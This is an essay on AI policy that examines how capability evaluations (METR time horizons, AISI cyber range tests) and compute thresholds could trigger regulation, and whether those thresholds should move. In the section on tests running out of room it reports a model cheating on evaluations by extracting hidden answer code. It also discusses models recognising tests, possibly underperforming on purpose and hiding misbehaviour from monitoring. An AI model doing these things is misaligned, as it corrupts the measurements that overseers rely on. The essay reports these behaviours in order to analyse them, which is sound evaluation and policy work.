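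An index is more useful when the danger line concerns the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a benchmark index the company uses. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

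That is still a judgment about research speed, not a measurement of harm. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

### Task length

METR's own measure, the "time horizon" introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has more intuitive units. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much less.

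METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. Each model attempts the same tasks several times. METR then fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens its horizon by a factor of about ten.

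The 50% time horizon averages very uneven results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's update of its task suite (2026) puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, from a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly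 every 3.6 months.

The time to reach a chosen danger line follows directly:

months = doubling time × log₂(danger line ÷ present horizon)

Suppose dangerous capability begins at a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), and the present horizon is 40 hours. About two doublings remain, which would take seven months at the latest rate and 14 months at the original rate. Under METR's original trend, the one-month horizon would have been reached in 2030.

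The choice of a month is the weak point, because METR treats it as a milestone, not as the length of task at which a model becomes dangerous, and the right length would differ from one danger to another. METR's list of the measure's limitations (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a 12-hour software horizon might manage visual tasks of only 7 to 18 minutes. A regulator could learn even less from its software horizon about whether it could guide a novice through laboratory biology.

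METR has used time horizons to argue that danger is some way off. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in line with the trend. METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to let them automate AI research or spread copies of themselves beyond human control, and it judged the new model to be an incremental development. This is close to an estimate of the remaining training effort, but METR judges what is "incremental" by the similarity of methods and uses rather than by FLOP.

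### A 32-step network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking. It uses tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code, and reports the task length, or horizon, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than that trend predicted.

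A real attack chains many skills, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

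Very different models can average 16 steps out of 32, so a forecaster in March who knew only that first average could not have concluded that half the distance remained. A model whose attempts all stopped after step 16 would never succeed, while one that failed immediately in half its attempts and finished the rest would have the same average and a 50% success rate.

The forecaster might assume that all the steps are equally hard and that any failure ends the attempt. An average of 16 steps then implies about a 95% chance of success at each step, and about 22% of attempts would reach the end. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts. Under these assumptions, that has about a 9% chance, so it could be bad luck. A few unusually hard steps near the end would also explain it.

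The later result suggests that such steps matter. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Much of the improvement came from the three attempts that got past the obstacles and finished.

A forecast in months would have overestimated the time until a model completed the attack. If the first 16 steps take a person half the 20 hours, Opus 4.6 needed one doubling in task length to cover the whole attack. That would take 4.7 months on AISI's February estimate, or eight months on its November estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after about two months. A forecaster could reasonably have expected some model to complete the attack within a year, but had no basis for saying how much training it would take. Without compute figures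 for the two models, nobody outside Anthropic can say even now. The improvement may have come from a new training run, better post-training, or both.

The danger line used here for an autonomous cyberattack requires breaking into a defended network, so completing The Last Ones simulation doesn't meet it. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access, has no active defenders, and doesn't penalize setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

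A 30% success rate is still serious when an attacker can try again. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Real defenders, though, might respond to the first failed attempt by closing that route to later ones.

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. AISI concludes that capability can jump between versions of the same model. It adds that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

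### Tests that run out of room

A test can measure how far models are from dangerous capability only while they still fail parts of it. METR warns that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it used until November. Only 31 of that suite's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks of eight hours or more. Such scores give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

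Near this ceiling, small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon by hours. METR's review of its modelling choices (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of almost 12 hours, but only 7 hours 11 minutes on tasks that METR has kept private. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public ones. METR also tried counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the horizon to 9 hours even though the altered record was strictly better.

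Cheating made an even larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gives three results from the same attempts:

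| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That judgment may well be right, but METR didn't base it on the test.

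The standard reply is that the rate of progress is much more certain than any single value. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual tasks hardly affect the estimated rate. *how to game the metr plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were, and that a company could train for those tasks because their topics were public. A commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game but thought exponential progress was hard to dispute.

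Rapid doubling also reduces the effect of some errors on the forecast. If a horizon doubles every four months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the forecast date by only four months. But the estimated growth rate depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Harder tests can restore the missing range, and AISI is adding active defences to its simulations. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) agree that cyber tests now probably need human defenders, but note that these tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

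### Tasks with a clear answer

Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes models look much closer to doing real work than they are. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than one would predict by extending METR's chart.

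METR's November results partly support him. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This gap matters less for hacking, where success is easy to check, than for choosing a research direction or helping a novice whose laboratory experiment has gone wrong.

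### What a test fails to bring out

A low score can also reflect a weak test setup. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use far more text than benchmarks usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was about one point or less on two software benchmarks that already had generous limits.

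The most relevant results come from 71 short hacking challenges, on which all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress by more with each generation. AISI's cyber horizon has this weakness because it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI set that limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

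McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques, so a determined attacker might get more from the same models. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, from what almost anyone could spend to what only a wealthy attacker could. This wouldn't reveal techniques that nobody has invented yet, but it would stop a regulator from concluding that a model is far from dangerous capability just because it was tested on a small budget.

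A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, it will appear further from dangerous capability than it is, and a larger budget won't correct the error.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. METR says that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. An outside tester couldn't do it by running the finished model a few more times.

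### Predicting capability before training

Capability tests, unlike compute counts, require a model that is at least partly trained, and they detect a capability only once the model has some of it. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs to forecast capability from compute.

Meta's forecast for Llama 3 on a science test, described earlier, was only slightly too low. OpenAI reported similar success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a selection of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Both companies were forecasting their own models, with methods and data they knew, on tests where smaller models already showed some ability.

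David Owen of Epoch AI tested such forecasts more broadly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extended trends across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on many hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. A dangerous capability is more like an individual task. If a developer predicted that a model would complete a network attack in 30% of attempts, an 18-point error would mean the true rate was 12% or 48%.

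These forecasts work best when methods stay the same, but methods have changed recently. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. A forecast based on the earlier relationship between compute and capability would have predicted less capability from the same training runs. No developer appears to have published a compute-based forecast of a dangerous capability before a training run and then compared it with the result.

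Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a way to halt the largest training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they defend compute as the trigger because capability tests can find only the dangers that someone thought to test for, while a limit on compute applies whatever a model turns out to do. That is an advantage for a precautionary rule, but the limit gives no warning of an unforeseen danger in a model below it, and nobody can say how far such a model is from a capability that no one has described.

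## Whether and how thresholds should move

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As developers use more chips, more of them train models above it, including companies far behind the leaders, so it no longer singles out the leaders. Better methods also make the models just below it more capable, so it becomes too high to cover all the models that pose a particular danger.

Lawmakers could leave the compute threshold where it is, lower it, raise it, tie it to the largest training run, or replace it with one based on company size. The right choice depends on what they want the threshold to do.

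### Leaving the number alone

A fixed threshold lets a company work out, before it orders any chips, whether the law will cover its next model. Officials also can't change it under pressure from the industry or its critics. If the duties are light, such as notifying a government and publishing a safety plan, an imperfect threshold does little harm.

The drawback is that a fixed threshold selects less and less. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed the European and American thresholds:

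| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They expect each year to add more new models than the year before.

The forecast starts from total AI compute. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, training compute grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate analysis of chip supply and spending suggests 3.4x for all AI work. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times as much weight, which gives growth of about 4.1x a year. They assume that 40% of the compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes into experiments, running models and other work.

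They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Finally, they draw models at random from each size range until the compute for that range runs out, and count how many exceed each threshold.

The database includes only models that meet a test of importance, such as many citations or a training cost above $1 million, so the counts are probably too low. The laws could cover fewer models than forecast, because some models are available only in China and the AI Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose. They could also cover more, because the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among large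 and small models as they did before reasoning models appeared.

The forecast also counts models rather than companies, and one developer can release a dozen models above 10^25 FLOP in a few years. Much of its paperwork would carry over from one model to the next, so the burden on industry would probably grow more slowly than the number of models, although evaluators would still have more models to examine.

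For a specific danger, the more serious problem is that the required compute can fall below a fixed threshold as methods improve.

### Lowering the number as methods improve

Lowering the threshold deals with that problem directly. To keep a tenfold safety buffer, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after a year of 3x progress.

The most developed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could carry out training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if they reported them and accepted monitoring. An international technical body could change the limits.

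These limits are far below any in current law. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the agreement would allow, and even Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the limit. The separate limit on post-training is unusual because it restricts how much more training anyone can give a model that already exists. Model A, the invented model that needs another 2 × 10^23 FLOP before it can carry out an autonomous cyberattack, could not legally receive that training. Training that added a skill with only 10^22 FLOP would still be within the limit.

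Barnett, who works at the same institute, bases his analysis in *The Closing Window* on this agreement and describes how states would enforce it:

- They would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers.
- They would track chip production, so that new chips went only to those centers.
- Monitoring of the hardware would show whether anyone was using the chips for prohibited training, and rival states could check the results.

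Small or narrow training runs could continue, and so could the use of existing models.

The agreement would also restrict research, because a limit on training compute weakens whenever someone publishes a more efficient method. The restrictions would cover work that increases general-purpose capability, as well as distributed training, in which many separate clusters train one model together. Barnett's earlier study found that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

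Enforcing those restrictions would be difficult. Governments could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a state that recruited many of them for a secret program might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a government that won't open its military data centers to inspectors may not open its classified research either. Restrictions on people would also matter much less if AI systems could do the research.

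Barnett argues that lowering the threshold must eventually fail if methods keep improving. At first, states only have to permit less training in monitored data centers. Later, the compute needed for dangerous capability becomes small enough for unmonitored clusters, so states have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually the training fits on the single consumer graphics chip mentioned earlier.

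An Nvidia A100 running at top speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations. If a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 before one A100 could meet it in a year. That would take roughly 8 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 4 years if it fell by a factor of 10.

Distributed training could cause governments to lose control earlier, because a hundred small clusters might together complete a training run too large for any one of them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or using intelligence agencies. New methods for getting more out of a model at run time could have a similar effect, although very heavy use might still need large clusters that states already monitor.

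The argument holds only if progress continues at the smallest scales. Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller efficiency gains in tiny training runs than in large ones, and some capabilities may need a minimum amount of compute whatever the method. In that case, the single-chip scenario might be decades away or never happen. But Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which is hard to dispute because a government can't make developers forget a method once it is public.

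Most governments aren't trying to stop anyone from training a model, and Barnett accepts that the monitoring he describes matters less to those that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. A falling threshold is still a problem for them because each reduction brings in more developers, most of whose models are harmless. The regulator also has to know how far to lower the threshold, which depends on how much compute a dangerous capability requires and how fast that amount is falling. Published estimates of that rate range from about 2x to 60x a year.

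### Raising the number

Evidence that the models just above a threshold are safe is one reason to raise it, and a shortage of people to examine them all is a quite different one.

Suppose developers have thoroughly tested 50 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and found no dangerous capability in any of them. Testing the fifty-first as thoroughly seems a poor use of skilled evaluators, who could be studying a model ten times larger. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free them to do so and spare smaller companies the expense of testing.

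But test results go out of date as methods improve, as they do for exemptions based on a model known to be safe. The evidence would have to be recent, and the regulator would have to be willing to lower the threshold again.

Evaluators are scarce, and Kumar and Manning warn that governments may not build enough capacity if they underestimate how many models their rules will cover. To keep the number of models above the European threshold at about 30 until the end of 2028, the Commission would have to raise the threshold beyond 10^26, because the median forecast is 81 models above that level.

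A regulator's workload isn't evidence of how dangerous models are, though. If 80 companies can train a model that helps people build weapons, the problem is worse than if two can, and raising the threshold to reduce that workload would exempt most of them. A government could instead reduce the duties for each model or hire more staff. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also exempt harmless models from the duties the threshold triggers, one at a time, when their providers contest the presumption.

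### Following the largest run

Another option is to define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. If the fraction were a tenth and the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and it would rise as soon as someone did a larger run.

Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that each year from 2025 to 2028, developers will release 14 to 16 models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

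The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run is steady because it depends on how developers divide compute among models. Suppose the largest run uses a fifth of a year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it use 90%. Together, those models use 4.5 times as much compute as the largest run. If the average one uses 30% as much as the largest, there are 15 of them. Doubling every developer's chips would not change these proportions, so there would still be 15.

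The difference from 165 and 81 is smaller than it looks, because those are running totals and this is a yearly count. At 15 a year, about 60 models would be within the range at release over four years, compared with about 135 new models above 10^25. The main advantage is that a regulator could stop supervising older models as the leading models advanced.

In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. It is also much easier for the regulator, who has to rank models but not estimate how much compute any danger requires. And it focuses attention on the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

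Under this advice, the threshold would have no fixed relation to danger. A model can drop out of the top 20 because rivals trained larger ones, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. Suppose the leading model of 2026 can carry out a serious cyberattack, and by 2029, 30 companies have models that match it. Those models might all rank below the top 20 by then, in which case the threshold would cover none of them.

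Developers would also find such a rule hard to follow on their own, because they don't know how much compute their competitors use. OpenAI, for instance, hasn't published a figure for Astra. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce a number once a year, which would restore most of the certainty of a fixed threshold.

Setting a threshold as a ratio can also give very different results from setting it by rank. If one company trained a model with 20 times as much compute as anyone else, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover only that company, while a rule for the top 20 models would still cover 20.

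### Containing a danger and watching the leaders

The arguments for lowering and raising the threshold conflict because they serve different aims. A threshold meant to contain a known danger has to fall as that danger comes to require less compute, while one meant to monitor the leading developers has to rise as they train larger models.

With invented starting figures, suppose that a dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP today, that the largest run also took 10^27, and that a regulator wants a threshold ten times lower than either. The two aims then call for the same number, 10^26. If efficiency improves 3x a year and the largest run grows 4x a year, they soon call for very different ones:

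| Years from now | To stay ten times below the danger | To stay ten times below the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

The two thresholds move apart by a factor of 12 each year. After two years, a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, nine times what the dangerous capability then requires, and be exempt from a rule whose threshold rises with the compute of the leading models. After three years, a rule meant to contain the danger would cover models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest model.

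No single threshold can serve both aims for long, but a law could set two. Developers near the frontier would test broadly for new dangers, while everyone above a much lower threshold would check only for dangers already found. The regulator could use the frontier developers' results to set the lower threshold, starting from the training compute of the first model found to have a dangerous capability and reducing it as training methods improve. This would work only if that model's developer supplied a full compute figure.

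### Regulating the company

Some lawyers would avoid much of this by applying the law to large companies. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists revenue among the alternatives to counting FLOP, along with benchmark scores, number of users, type of use and number of parameters.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for a company-based law. They argue that any rule based on a model's characteristics, such as training compute, may go out of date quickly, and that even an agency with the power to update the rule may find it hard to do so. Like Hooker, they note that an AI product's risks depend on the whole system. American regulators have long supervised whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

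This would deal with several problems described earlier. A company's duties could extend to its tools, its run-time compute and the models it uses only internally, none of which a training total measures. They could also cover harms that have little to do with scale, since a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish plans for protecting children as well as for preventing catastrophes.

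A small company can train a dangerous model without reaching a limit set in dollars. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a company could train several models of that size in a year and still spend less than $1 billion on research. As the compute required for a given capability falls, smaller and smaller companies will be able to afford it. A dollar limit therefore misses latecomers, just as a fixed compute threshold does. A revenue threshold can also apply too late, since a laboratory may finish a powerful model before it has anything to sell.

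Lawmakers can reduce that last problem by counting spending as an alternative to revenue. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this would cover a laboratory that spent billions a year without selling anything.

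Ball and Ramakrishnan propose company-based rules but don't claim that these should replace every other kind. Such rules are best suited to supervising the organisations that build the most powerful systems. They offer much less protection against someone who downloads a public model and fine-tunes it for an attack.

### Who can change the numbers

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It must do so when necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". The article's examples of relevant changes are better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

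Those two examples support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then reach 10^25. The reference to the state of the art fits somewhat better with the aim of tracking the leading developers, but the Commission could defend a change in either direction.

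American regulators have had less freedom:

- In California, only the legislature can change SB 53's threshold. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting in January 2027.
- Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to revise its reporting thresholds, but Trump revoked the order before the department changed the 10^26 figure.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, where officials could only raise the thresholds, they could respond to a growing number of covered companies but not to a dangerous model below 10^26.

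Kumar and Manning mention that the Commerce Department's export control bureau could also change the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

No regulator appears to have used any of these powers to move a threshold, and the European threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. This is understandable in the Commission's case, because its duties for the most advanced models had applied for little more than a year.

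Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. It acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make more sense. That would avoid repeatedly lowering the compute threshold, but someone would first have to identify which models to test.

### The dispute over 10^25

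The choice of threshold became a political argument in the autumn of 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which included an outline for federal legislation. The same day, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued that the rules would burden smaller developers with costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb.

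The figure doesn't seem to come from Amodei's outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) both describe his five proposals, and neither mentions an amount of compute:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release.
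2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

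The 10^25 figure appears in Anthropic's June framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic began offering members of Congress a draft bill in October, and that a company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. Sacks attacked the draft in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He made the same objection in November, so he was probably still thinking of the draft bill, though EconoTimes neither quotes him nor names the document he meant.

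The objection is mostly wrong about startups under the June framework. A company with $100 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. The draft bill may be different, since it is unclear from the published accounts whether the bill kept the financial conditions.

The financial conditions also largely determine which companies the framework covers. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which any company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore exempt only rich companies whose largest model used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Sacks's argument is stronger for those companies, because a large software business might train such a model for its own products while remaining far from the frontier.

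Whether the law should cover them depends on its aim. Sacks wants to confine it to the leaders. In September he objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). By that standard 10^25 is clearly too low, and a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would suit him better. Anthropic says it based the scope of its framework on its current understanding of how much training potentially dangerous models require. If a dangerous model can be trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, it doesn't matter that the leaders use 100 times as much. But the framework includes no evidence for 10^25, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is cautious, about right or already too high.

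Amodei's fifth proposal avoids the question of moving thresholds by tying the strongest power to a model's capabilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in an essay that Common Dreams describes, that judging models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says that Anthropic's draft bill did not attempt the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. CNA reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

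Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a law, Congress could set a high threshold to monitor the leading developers while a state set a lower one to guard against a particular danger. CNA reports that the October draft would instead have overridden certain state laws, including California's.
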